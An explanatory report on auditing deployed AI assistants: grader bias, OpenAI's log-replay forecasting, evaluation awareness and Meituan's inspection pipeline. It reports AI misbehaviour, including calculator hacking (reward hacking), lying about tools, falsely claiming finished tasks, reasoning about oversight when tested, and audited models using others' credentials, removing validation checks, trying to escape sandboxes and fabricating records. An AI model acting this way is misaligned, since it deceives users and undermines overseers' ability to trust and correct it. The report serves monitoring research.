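Operators often use their own models as graders. Williams and colleagues graded GPT-5-series models with GPT-5, and Sharma and colleagues used Claude to rate Claude's conversations. Such a grader might rate answers that resemble its own too leniently, or miss an error because it would make the same one.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, and every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so taking names off transcripts does little to prevent it. Models also favoured answers from their own family by about the same amount, but this calculation included each model's ranking of its own answers, so it doesn't establish a separate family effect. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) provides more direct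 evidence of a family effect, using image captions. Among graders built on Qwen models, nine of the 12 pairings of a grader with a different Qwen-based model showed a preference for the related model.

Some of this apparent favouritism may be ordinary error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a model that answers a question badly may also judge answers to it badly. It proposes checking whether the grader prefers its own wrong answer more often than an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability.

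These studies measure how highly a grader ranks or scores an answer, whereas an audit grader usually decides whether a defined failure occurred. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, is closer to that task. It compared the failure rates that several graders assigned and found no strong pattern of graders assigning lower rates to models from their own family. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their OpenAI grader might be "marking its own homework" when it compares companies. They repeated the comparison with another grader, o3, and only five of the 105 pairs of models changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the result shows little about favouritism towards OpenAI.

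The evidence therefore doesn't show that a same-family grader will always miss failures, but the operator can check its own case by running a grader from another developer on the same random sample. People should then read every turn on which the two graders disagree, and some on which they agree, since both could make the same mistake. If the operator is comparing assistants, it should measure the grader's errors separately for each one. If the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of sound turns from one assistant and 0.4% from another, the second would appear to fail less often by 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the true failure rate in the worked example.

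## Replaying logged conversations to see what the test suite missed

A failure rate estimated from logs describes a model that people are already using. If the housing office plans to switch to a newer model, it will want to know beforehand whether that model also invents deadlines. Operators usually rely on a fixed test suite for this. They can also replay their logs, which means giving the new model a logged prefix and grading its answer.

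### Why a fixed suite misses failures

A test suite may cover too little because its writers include only the failures they imagined. OpenAI adds that suites can saturate and stop distinguishing one model from the next. Four successive GPT-5 models each had a 0.0% failure rate for extremist content on Challenging Prompts, its suite of messages that earlier models handled badly. In ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues measured 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 such failures per 100,000 replies for the same four models. These rates are low, but the suite did not detect the changes between models.

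The prompts in a suite are also unrepresentative, because people choose them for being difficult. A model's failure rate on them therefore differs from the rate users encounter, and the two can move in opposite directions. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on test prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate for the same category in ChatGPT traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

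Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. An exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py" can be enough to reveal the test. Not all tests have this weakness. OpenAI points out that many of its own use messages from production traffic, which look like ordinary requests.

### The five steps of Deployment Simulation

OpenAI calls its version of replay Deployment Simulation. Three members of the team published an earlier version in December 2025, and the June 2026 study uses slightly refined versions of its misalignment categories. The method has five steps:

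1. Pick user messages at random from the recent traffic of the current model, Y. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model, X, write the next reply in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grader for each kind, and use the graders to estimate how often each failure will occur.
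5. After releasing X, run the same graders on its real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the failure rate when model X answers prefixes from model Y's traffic, and r(X) for the rate once people are using X. The forecast is simply that the two will be about equal:

r(X) ≈ r(X → Y)

The fifth step is the most unusual because it produces a forecast, which is easier to prove wrong than a pass mark on a fixed test suite. If the forecast is 12 failures per 100,000 replies, the operator will find out within weeks whether it was badly mistaken.

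The study tracks 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve prohibited or sensitive content, such as hate, sexual content and encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine concern the model's conduct, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task it hadn't. The rates apply to the ChatGPT traffic that OpenAI analysed, which excluded business customers and conversations with attachments, among other things.

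### Did the forecasts get the direction right?

Before releasing a model, an operator first wants to know which failures will become more common. Williams and colleagues could compare replay with Challenging Prompts for nine kinds of prohibited content across three model changes (GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4), which gave 27 cases.

| Change in the real failure rate | Cases | Replay right | Challenging Prompts right |
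|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| **All** | **27** | **20 (74%)** | **16 (59%)** |

The study emphasises the first row, since large changes matter most. But an operator can't know in advance which rates will change by that much, so 92% isn't the chance that a particular forecast is right. For smaller changes, replay did no better than the suite, and both were close to guessing.

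Three of the suite's six misses in the first row were on extremism, where it recorded no failures for either model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, replay would have been right in nine of ten cases and the suite in seven. The extremism misses should still count because the suite failed to detect the changes, but the gap would probably be smaller with harder extremism prompts.

Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one model for which the team committed to its forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts from replay were correct in all four cases, and those from Challenging Prompts were correct in two. The other nine cases come from a retrospective analysis of earlier releases.

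### How close were the predicted rates?

OpenAI reports that the forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 at the median, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Over 60 forecasts, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Some of that correlation is easy to achieve because fabricated facts are much more common than extremist replies in all these models, so comparing the forecasts with a simple guess is more informative.

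The simplest guess is that the new model will fail as often as the old one. To compare this guess with replay, the team scored each forecast rate p against the K failures found in N replies:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

The score measures how surprising the result would be if the forecast were correct, so lower is better. Replay scored better than simply assuming no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure in GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse. With a p-value of 0.66, the study provides no evidence that replay was more accurate overall.

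The next table shows five of the 20 forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies. "Confirmation hacking" means asking the user for needless confirmation instead of doing the task.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
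| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two rows show how replay can help. The rate of lying about tools tripled, and replay predicted the new rate almost exactly. Anyone who assumed no change would have missed the increase. In the last three rows, replay predicted that the rate would fall, but it rose.

The scoring formula gives common failures far more weight than rare ones. Replay lost slightly more on fabricated facts than it gained on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining gap between replay and the simple guess. Without the error on calculator hacking, the two methods would have scored about the same. The formula gives little weight to extremism, where replay was closer than the simple guess but the counts were tiny. An operator that cares more about rare, serious failures might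 reasonably weight the results differently, as long as it chooses the weights before seeing the results.

Replay did better in the cases where accuracy matters most. Its error was smaller than that of a simple guess of no change for eight of the 11 kinds of failure whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the other nine. This difference is partly inevitable, because a guess of no change can't be far wrong when the rate has changed little.

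The way Williams and colleagues handled their mistakes makes the results more credible. They registered their predictions publicly on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They improved the replay software after the release and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Later they found they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made replay look better. Correcting the error raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

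They also found an error in the rates they had derived from Challenging Prompts. Before the correction, replay beat those rates in eight of nine categories (p = 0.006), and afterwards in six of nine (p = 0.047). Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they say readers should not treat the second result as confirmation, even though its p-value is below the usual 0.05 threshold.

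None of these comparisons tests the graders. The same grader produces both the forecast and the "actual" rate, so if it misses half of all fabricated facts, it will probably miss about half in both cases, and the forecast will still look accurate. Operators therefore need people to check the graders separately.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a failure that OpenAI had not been tracking. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. If someone asked it to add up a year's rent, it might enter the sum in the tool and present the total as something it had looked up. The total could well be right, but the user would wrongly believe a source supported it.

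OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage. This behaviour was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in any GPT-5 release studied. No existing test targeted it, and the earlier model's logged replies would not have revealed it because it was new. Replay can reveal such a failure because the new model writes the reply.

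Williams and colleagues ran their automated search on simulated GPT-5.1 traffic and found calculator hacking. They conclude that the search "would have surfaced" the failure before release. OpenAI uses the same wording once in its announcement, but elsewhere writes that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", which could be read as a claim that the failure was actually caught before release. Williams and colleagues describe the detection as retrospective. They already knew about the failure when they ran the test, and it was fairly common, so the result is only modest evidence that replay would catch an unknown or rarer failure.

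The study's worst forecast later involved the same failure. For GPT-5.4, replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. According to the forecast, the problem would nearly disappear, but it more than tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

### Where the large errors came from

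A forecast can fail because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

In the first ratio on the right, the model and the environment stay the same and only the conversations change. In the second, the model answers its own users' messages in both cases, so any difference comes mainly from the environment. The two effects can offset each other. If the older conversations halve the forecast and the environment doubles it, the forecast will look perfect.

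Most of the large errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because engineers can improve an environment but can't control what users will ask. The GPT-5.4 results don't test the fix, so only forecasts for later models can show how much it helped.

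### Can a model tell replay from real use?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. A grader searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while answering for explicit statements that the conversation was a test of its alignment. Another grader looked for "metagaming", which OpenAI defined in March 2026 as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario of the task, such as wondering whether hidden checks will run later. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test.

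| Source of the conversations | Detector called it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

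The detector's figure ranged from 98.9% to 100% across all the traditional tests. On this evidence, replayed conversations are about as hard to recognise as real ones are. The real conversations the detector mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The three measures can produce very different results for the same test. The detector recognised nearly every AIME question as a test, but GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about scoring or oversight when answering them. A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. The 26.8% for scheming is also not typical of the 15 tests it combines. Williams and colleagues' detailed figures show that nearly all of it came from one test, in which the model had a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation, and that the rate was zero in eight of the others.

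In this comparison, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own traffic. In a real forecast, a new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the comparison doesn't show whether the new model would detect the change in style.

Measures based on written reasoning could also become less reliable. During a stage of OpenAI's o3 training that included no alignment training, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, metagaming then fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by release. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its metagaming.

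### When a test makes a model look worse

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour on a safety test with their behaviour in comparable real situations. All six did worse on the test, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises one.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports results from a test of whether agents respected warnings they came across during a task, and from real cases in anonymised logs of the coding agent Codex. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower on the test than on the real cases. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

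Success depended on the model's guess about the purpose of the test. When models correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. In a follow-up experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the purpose did. The correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and a wrong one lowered it.

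The test situations only approximately matched real ones, and six models are a small sample. The experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison because it changed only what the models were told. An operator therefore can't correct a suite's results by assuming that the real failure rate is higher. The real rate can be higher or lower than the suite's, and a comparison with logs can help show which.

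### One reply at a time

Deployment Simulation regenerates and grades only the last reply, so it reveals little about intent drift. If an auditor cuts the housing session after the first message, for example, the new model might answer correctly and mention no deadline. The woman would then have no reason to ask about a missed deadline, and the rest of the session would probably go differently. Replay can't show how, because the log contains only what she wrote in response to the old model.

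If the auditor cuts the session after the second message, the prefix already contains the invented deadline, an error the new model didn't make. The new model might repeat the deadline, or it might check the eligibility page and correct it. An operator would want to know which, but this test measures how well the model recovers from an error, not how often it makes one.

After the sixth message, the new model's context contains five replies it didn't write, including the remark about dishonest people. The auditor can grade how the model handles the request about the form, but can't find out whether the woman would have made that request if the assistant had been more polite three messages earlier.

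Williams and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. Those estimates concern failures that a grader can see in a single reply, so the finding doesn't apply to failures that develop over several replies. The auditor would also need a model to write the user's messages in the additional turns, so those messages would not come from the log.

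### Simulating the tools

Replay is hardest with agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one session. The results of those calls depend on files, websites and services that have changed since the original conversation. The operator also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it could cause the damage that the operator is trying to predict.

The team's solution was to have another model, GPT-5.4, invent the response to each tool call. To make the responses realistic, it gave this simulator:

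- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any temporary errors;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run harmless commands;
- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

The team tried this on Codex sessions from OpenAI's own staff, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. For each session, a GPT-5.4 judge saw a real ending and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when none of the aids were used and 49.5% of the time when all of them were, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

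This shows that the simulation could fool GPT-5.4, but other judges might do better. The team also used agents to improve the simulator's instructions against this judge over eight rounds, although it strengthened the judge in alternate rounds. A better sign is that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own staff traffic, its failure rates were within, or nearly within, the margin of error of the real ones. The simulation also indicated before release that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

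The copy of the original session becomes less useful when the new model acts differently, because the log then has no matching tool calls. This could be a serious gap, since that is when an operator most needs a forecast. According to Infobae, OpenAI has since warned that inconsistent tool responses can reveal to a model that a replay is artificial and change its behaviour, and that each generation of models is better at noticing these inconsistencies.

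### What outsiders can do with WildChat

Outside auditors don't have recent production traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether the public WildChat collection could substitute for it. They had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT traffic.

The typical error was about threefold. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in a thousand replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but too rough to tell whether a rate has doubled. Some forecasts were much worse, and a range that covers 95% of all forecasts has to extend to a factor of 11 in either direction. WildChat also gives limited help in choosing between models. Williams and colleagues found that it identified the model with the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

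Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, even though the conversations predate the model by more than a year. The estimated rates had far larger errors for the categories most connected with agents, which is unsurprising because WildChat conversations are mostly short and rarely involve tools. An outsider could use WildChat to check a chatbot for hateful replies, but should not rely on it to conclude that a coding agent is safe.

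The study and the blog post give slightly different figures for this test. Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT traffic. For the misalignment categories, the study gives 2.5-fold with the model's reasoning and 3.1-fold without it, while Sheahan and Carroll give 3.6-fold and 4.0-fold. They explain that they included additional models (o3 and GPT-5, as well as the study's three). The lists of categories also differ a little. OpenAI's figure of 1.5-fold for production traffic is lower than the 1.75-fold average because it is a median, which a few very large errors hardly affect.

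Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They gave each model 10,000 prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any behaviour it considered misaligned, without giving it a list of categories. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented multi-turn scenarios involving deception, sabotage and other serious risks. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

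Such close agreement between ordinary chats and extreme scenarios is odd. It might mean that a model's everyday conduct predicts its conduct when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that common faults such as inventing facts or complying too readily dominate both scores. If so, neither ranking shows much about rare and dangerous behaviour. They don't know which explanation is right. They had no production data from the other companies, so nobody has checked the ranking against those models' real failure rates.

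### Criticism and the lack of replications

No group outside OpenAI appears to have published a replication of Deployment Simulation. OpenAI developed the method, chose the categories, supplied the graders and holds the data. Another large developer could repeat the study on its own traffic, and Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to test how well public data predicts their models' behaviour. The error rates published so far cover only one company's chatbot over about eight months.

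Outside commentary is sparse. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi reviewed OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5, which included results from production-like traffic. In those results, the model pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers more often than its predecessor, but it invented tool results and passed off partial answers as complete less often. OpenAI suggested that the graders might be raising more false alarms for the new model and planned to investigate. The blogger agreed this was possible, but argued that a company without time to examine the flaws in its test has to "assume the worst case" until it does.

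That criticism of how OpenAI used the results is fair, but it doesn't apply to replay itself. Comparisons between models do depend on the grader making the same mistakes with each. But if a company looks for grader errors only when the results are bad, its published rates will be too low on average. It could avoid this by deciding before the run how many flagged and unflagged replies people will check for each model.

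### What deliberate tests still do better

Replaying logs can't replace tests designed to provoke a failure. A replay of one million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million, and the grader would still have to recognise it, whereas a red teamer can construct the dangerous situation directly and run it a thousand times. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

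Auditors could replay more of the conversations that look likely to go wrong and then correct for that selection, as they can when reading logs. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions, but note that it won't help if old conversations never create the conditions for the failure. If the housing office starts letting its assistant submit forms, no earlier claimant will have asked it to submit one. The office's old logs therefore can't show whether the assistant would submit a form before the claimant approved it, and someone has to write a test for that. An operator launching its first assistant has no logs to replay.

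Replaying logs also misses attacks that nobody has tried yet. Suppose an instruction hidden in an uploaded tenancy agreement can make the assistant reveal another claimant's details. Until someone uses this attack, the logs contain no example of it, so a replay would show a failure rate of zero. A security tester can try the attack before release.

OpenAI now treats these approaches as complements. *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, and counts Deployment Simulation as monitoring. In adversarial auditing, agents with large amounts of computing power search for ways to make a model fail. Infobae reports that in these audits, models used other people's credentials to complete a task, removed validation checks that blocked them, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricated records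 without telling the user. An operator that finds such behaviour in an audit should search its logs to see how often users encounter it.

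## Acting on the findings and reporting them

Once readers have confirmed a failure in the logs, the operator has to repair it and find out why the test suite missed it, because the same gap has probably let other failures through.

### Comparing each failure with the suite

The auditor searches the suite for a test that should have caught the failure. The repair depends on what turns up.

| What the auditor finds | Example from the housing assistant | Repair |
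|---|---|---|
| No test covered the failure | No test compares the rules in an answer with the retrieved page | Write tests for the general fault, using several rules |
| A test covered only a single-turn version | A test asks how to word the form, with no earlier messages | Add a test that starts from the real prefix |
| A test existed, but its pass criterion was wrong | A test passes any answer with the right income limit, even if it adds a deadline | Correct the criterion and regrade stored answers |
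| The test passed, but production still failed | The test supplies the whole page, while the live search returns an extract | Make the test match production and run it many times |

If no test covers the failure, the new tests should check for invented amounts and documents as well as invented deadlines. Copying the failed session into the suite is the quickest fix, but it checks little more than whether the assistant still invents a 30-day deadline. Some tests should use pages that do contain a deadline, because otherwise an assistant could pass by never mentioning deadlines.

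For failures that depend on context, hamel.dev suggests "N-1 testing", in which the tester gives the model all but the last turn of a real conversation and checks what it does next. The guide says this often works better than having another model play the user, though it is less flexible.

If a pass criterion is wrong, every earlier pass is in doubt. If the operator corrects the criterion without regrading the stored answers, the next model may seem worse only because the grading is stricter. A criterion can also be narrow on purpose. In Meituan's simulation test, a case passes if the agent took the required steps, did nothing forbidden and left the order in the right state. Politeness and language quality don't count, so inspectors check those separately in the same transcripts.

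If the test passed but production failed, the auditor should first rule out luck by repeating the test. For a failure that occurs in 5% of runs, the auditor needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the test still passes, its inputs may be too easy. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a system that decides whether a string in someone's code is a real password or key. The model sometimes assessed a nearby string instead because its name was more suspicious. The team noticed because its tests kept some of the clutter of real code, whereas a test with one obvious candidate would have hidden the problem.

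GitHub's team sorts errors by likely source: the model, prompt, input, pipeline, dataset or label. Labels are easy to overlook as a source of error. A developer who dismisses an alert may have replaced the leaked password, accepted the risk or wanted to get on with other work, so a dismissal doesn't prove that the alert was false. After each repair, the team reruns its tests and records the versions of the prompt, model, dataset and configuration. It changes one major thing at a time so that it can tell which change helped.

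### Shortening a failed session

Developers can find a cause more easily in two messages than in twenty. The auditor can drop everything after the faulty reply at once, since later turns can't have caused it, and then shorten the prefix:

1. Restore the original system prompt, model version and retrieved text. Generate the reply 20 times from the full prefix and count how often the failure returns.
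2. Remove one earlier exchange (a user message and its answer) and generate 20 more replies.
3. If the failure returns about as often, leave the exchange out. If not, put it back.
4. Repeat until removing any remaining exchange makes the failure rarer.

Twenty runs reveal only large differences. If 12 fail before a cut and eight fail after it, the cut may have made no difference.

The woman's first message and the retrieved page are enough to reproduce the invented deadline. Reproducing the advice about late claims also requires the assistant's first reply, because without it the assistant has no deadline to build on and may ask which one she means.

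When an auditor shortens a conversation, the assistant's reply sometimes stays the same but is no longer wrong. Suppose a claimant explains that her partner has his own flat, and the assistant still treats him as a member of the household. If the auditor removes her explanation, the same reply becomes reasonable. Someone therefore has to grade the shortened version afresh instead of checking whether the reply's wording matches the original.

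Other failures depend more on the conversation's length than on any one exchange, for example when the software cuts the first messages to make room. To check for this, the auditor can replace the exchanges removed to shorten the test with harmless ones of similar length and see whether the failure returns. If it does, the test has to stay long. Storing the full prefix is sensible in any case, with the short version beside it for debugging.

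Meituan cuts each failed conversation at the model's first wrong decision and keeps everything the model had received up to then, word for word. Jiang and colleagues reason that the later turns follow from a mistake that a corrected model would not make. Another model then writes a better reply for that point. It may use hindsight to identify the mistake, but not to add facts that were unavailable at the time. In one example, the order system showed only "not picked up", and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The corrected reply can drop that claim but can't state an order status that appeared later. Auditors who write model answers for a test suite should follow the same rule, or models will score well for lucky guesses.

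### How CARE separates suspicion, proof and blame

CARE, the process behind Meituan's model, inspects that model's live food-delivery conversations around the clock. It treats suspicion, confirmation and blame as separate decisions.

A screening model gives each conversation a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A low customer rating or a long conversation can raise the score but can't qualify a case as strong on its own. CARE then sends three groups for full inspection: the strongest cases, some near the screening threshold, and some with low scores or from rare categories. The last group can reveal failures that the screener doesn't yet recognise.

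The first step in confirming a failure is to analyse the conversation and tie each conclusion to evidence in the record. An independent reviewer then challenges the analysis. A final check requires that a single faulty turn has been identified and that the evidence is complete. Cases without enough evidence remain inconclusive. The judges don't see which model wrote the conversation or how earlier checks scored it, so they can't rely on the model's reputation.

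Only confirmed failures reach the last stage, which assigns responsibility. Where possible, CARE replays each case several times, changing only the model, the written procedure or the tools each time. If this doesn't isolate the cause, CARE records it as unknown. Only the model's own errors become training material.

Two refund conversations from Saudi Arabia show why the separation matters. In one, a frustrated customer asked about a cancelled order, and the agent gave no refund status and displayed an order from a different merchant. The first review rejected the analysis, and a second review found that the agent had behaved as intended, although its reply looked like a failure. The system had not identified the customer's order, so the rules allowed the agent only to ask which order the customer meant and suggest the displayed one.

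In the other conversation, the customer asked about an order from merchant A, and the agent reported on one from merchant B. The customer corrected the agent, which acknowledged the mistake, but the next order card still showed merchant B. The reviewers confirmed a failure but could not yet tell whether the model or the lookup tool was at fault, because the tool had also returned the order from merchant B. An operator that retrained the model at that point might have taught it to compensate for a broken tool.

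A frontier model from outside Meituan does the screening, analysis, review and attribution. Jiang and colleagues argue that a model diagnosing its own failures would reinforce its own errors. Using an outside model avoids this, but its analysis and review may still miss the same problems. The same inspection procedure also finds the failures used for training and scores new versions of Meituan's model. Meituan keeps the two sets of cases apart, but its model could still learn to avoid only the failures that the procedure detects and keep making the others. The team has not yet reported how well the inspection agrees with human readers across languages, or how accurate the attribution is.

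The next table shows the results after each round of retraining. The first two measures come from a frozen set of 559 simulated cases. Satisfaction is the share of four- and five-star ratings from real users, compared with GPT-5.4 over the same period.

| Rounds of retraining | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed bad cases | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
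| 0 | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.57 |
| 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.02 |
| 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.87 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.13 |
| 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.34 |
| 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.73 |

The bad-case rate barely changed between the first and fourth rounds, then halved in the fifth. Jiang and colleagues give no interval for the final figure of 11 cases out of 559, but a standard 95% interval would run from about 1.1% to 3.5%. The last two differences in satisfaction could be due to chance. Engineers also changed the surrounding software between versions, so the trend doesn't measure the effect of retraining alone. Meituan also has a financial interest in the outcome, since completely replacing GPT-5.4 cuts the cost of serving each order by 70.5%.

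The bad-case rate can also fall because a model attempts less. A version of the model retrained by a different method learned to hand customers to human staff in the first turn. Its bad-case rate was 1.88%, slightly better than the final model's, because it made so few decisions that could go wrong. But it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Operators should therefore publish a measure of completed tasks beside any failure rate.

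### Keeping some failures out of the repairs

If an operator fixes every failure it finds and adds a test for each, its system will soon pass the whole test suite. The score is then useful for confirming that old faults have not returned, but it reveals little about failures that nobody has found.

Suppose the housing office finds 40 sessions in which the assistant invented rules. It develops a fix using 30 of them and sets ten aside. With the fix, the assistant answers all 30 correctly but still invents rules in six of the ten, so the fix works much less well on sessions that weren't used to develop it. If the office had developed the fix using all 40, it would have seen a perfect score.

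The office should choose the held-out sessions at random, before anyone studies them for a fix. It should keep sessions from the same user on the same side of the split, and do the same with near-copies of an exchange. Otherwise, the held-out set will contain questions the developers have already solved. Near-copies can also dominate the training data for a fix. Meituan typically keeps at most two training examples of the same repeated request for a human agent, and at most five similar comforting replies.

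Held-out sessions are no longer a valid test once a developer has read the six failures and adjusted the prompt until they pass. Those sessions then belong with the other 30, and the office needs new ones. The held-out sessions also contain only the kinds of failure that readers recognised the first time, so the office should read a fresh random sample after the fix, with an open question, to see whether the fix has introduced new problems.

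New training can also damage behaviour that used to work. Meituan builds its simulation test from the latest written procedures, so the test can detect such damage only under the current rules. The team trains on failures from several versions of the procedures because it expects this to help the model follow whichever version it receives, but it has not tested that. An operator whose rules change often should keep some older tests with the rules that applied to them.

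### A report that others can check

The table gives a template for an audit report and fills it in for an invented audit of the housing assistant.

| Item | What to state | Invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Which product and whose conversations | All 48,200 sessions with the office's web assistant |
| Dates | First and last day | 1–30 June 2026 |
| Exclusions | Each reason, with a count | 4,500 sessions from users who opted out, 2,600 with attachments and 1,100 from staff, leaving 40,000 |
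| Versions | Model, system prompt and documents, with dates of changes | One model and one set of documents; new system prompt on 15 June |
| Sample | Size, method and who drew it | 1,000 sessions, drawn uniformly at random by an outside statistician |
| Codebook | Definitions, examples and the date it was fixed | Published in full; fixed on 3 July, before labelling began |
| Human labels | Who labelled, and the full counts of agreement | Two readers. For unsupported rules, both flagged 12 sessions, only one flagged 9, and neither flagged 979. They confirmed 18 after discussion |
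| Grader accuracy | Errors against human labels, for each kind of failure | For unsupported rules, it caught 14 of the 18 and wrongly flagged 9 of the other 982 |
| Rates | Counts, percentages and 95% intervals | Unsupported rule: 18 sessions, 1.8% (1.1–2.8%). Missed change of mind: 9, 0.9% (0.5–1.7%). Harmful evaluative language: 6, 0.6% (0.3–1.3%), of which 2 were warnings |
| Searched for and not found | Each failure, with the highest rate still plausible | Another claimant's details revealed: 0, up to 0.3%. False claim to have sent a form: 0, up to 0.3% |
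| Held-out sessions | How many, and whether anyone has used them | 200 further sessions, drawn at random and still unread |

The rates come from human labels, so they need no correction for the grader's mistakes. The grader's accuracy matters if the office wants to run it on the remaining sessions. The test included only 18 real failures, so the share of failures the grader catches could be anywhere from about 55% to 91%.

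Recording the change of system prompt lets people compare the two halves of the month. Suppose the readers found unsupported rules in 11 of 460 sessions before the change and 7 of 540 afterwards. The rate would have fallen from 2.4% to 1.3%, but a difference of this size could easily be chance, so the office would have little basis for announcing an improvement.

Failures that the readers did not find need the same care. A rate of 0.3% would mean about 120 sessions a month in which the assistant revealed someone else's details. The office also left out 17% of its sessions, including every one with an attachment, so its report provides no evidence about how well the assistant reads an attached tenancy agreement.

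### Who can verify it

Anyone can check the arithmetic in such a report and see whether its conclusions go beyond the population it covers. If the office publishes the grader's instructions, outsiders can also run them on public conversations and look at what the grader flags. But they can't check whether the 18 failures are real, or whether the readers missed others, without access to the audited conversations.

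Outsiders can't check the production rates that developers publish, either. Williams and colleagues state their population, exclusions and dates, and they froze their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the actual rates. But they describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect, and outsiders can't regrade the traffic because OpenAI publishes only totals and comparisons. An outsider could have the same model answer WildChat conversations and compare the resulting rates with the published ones, but these estimates are so rough that they would expose only a badly wrong figure.

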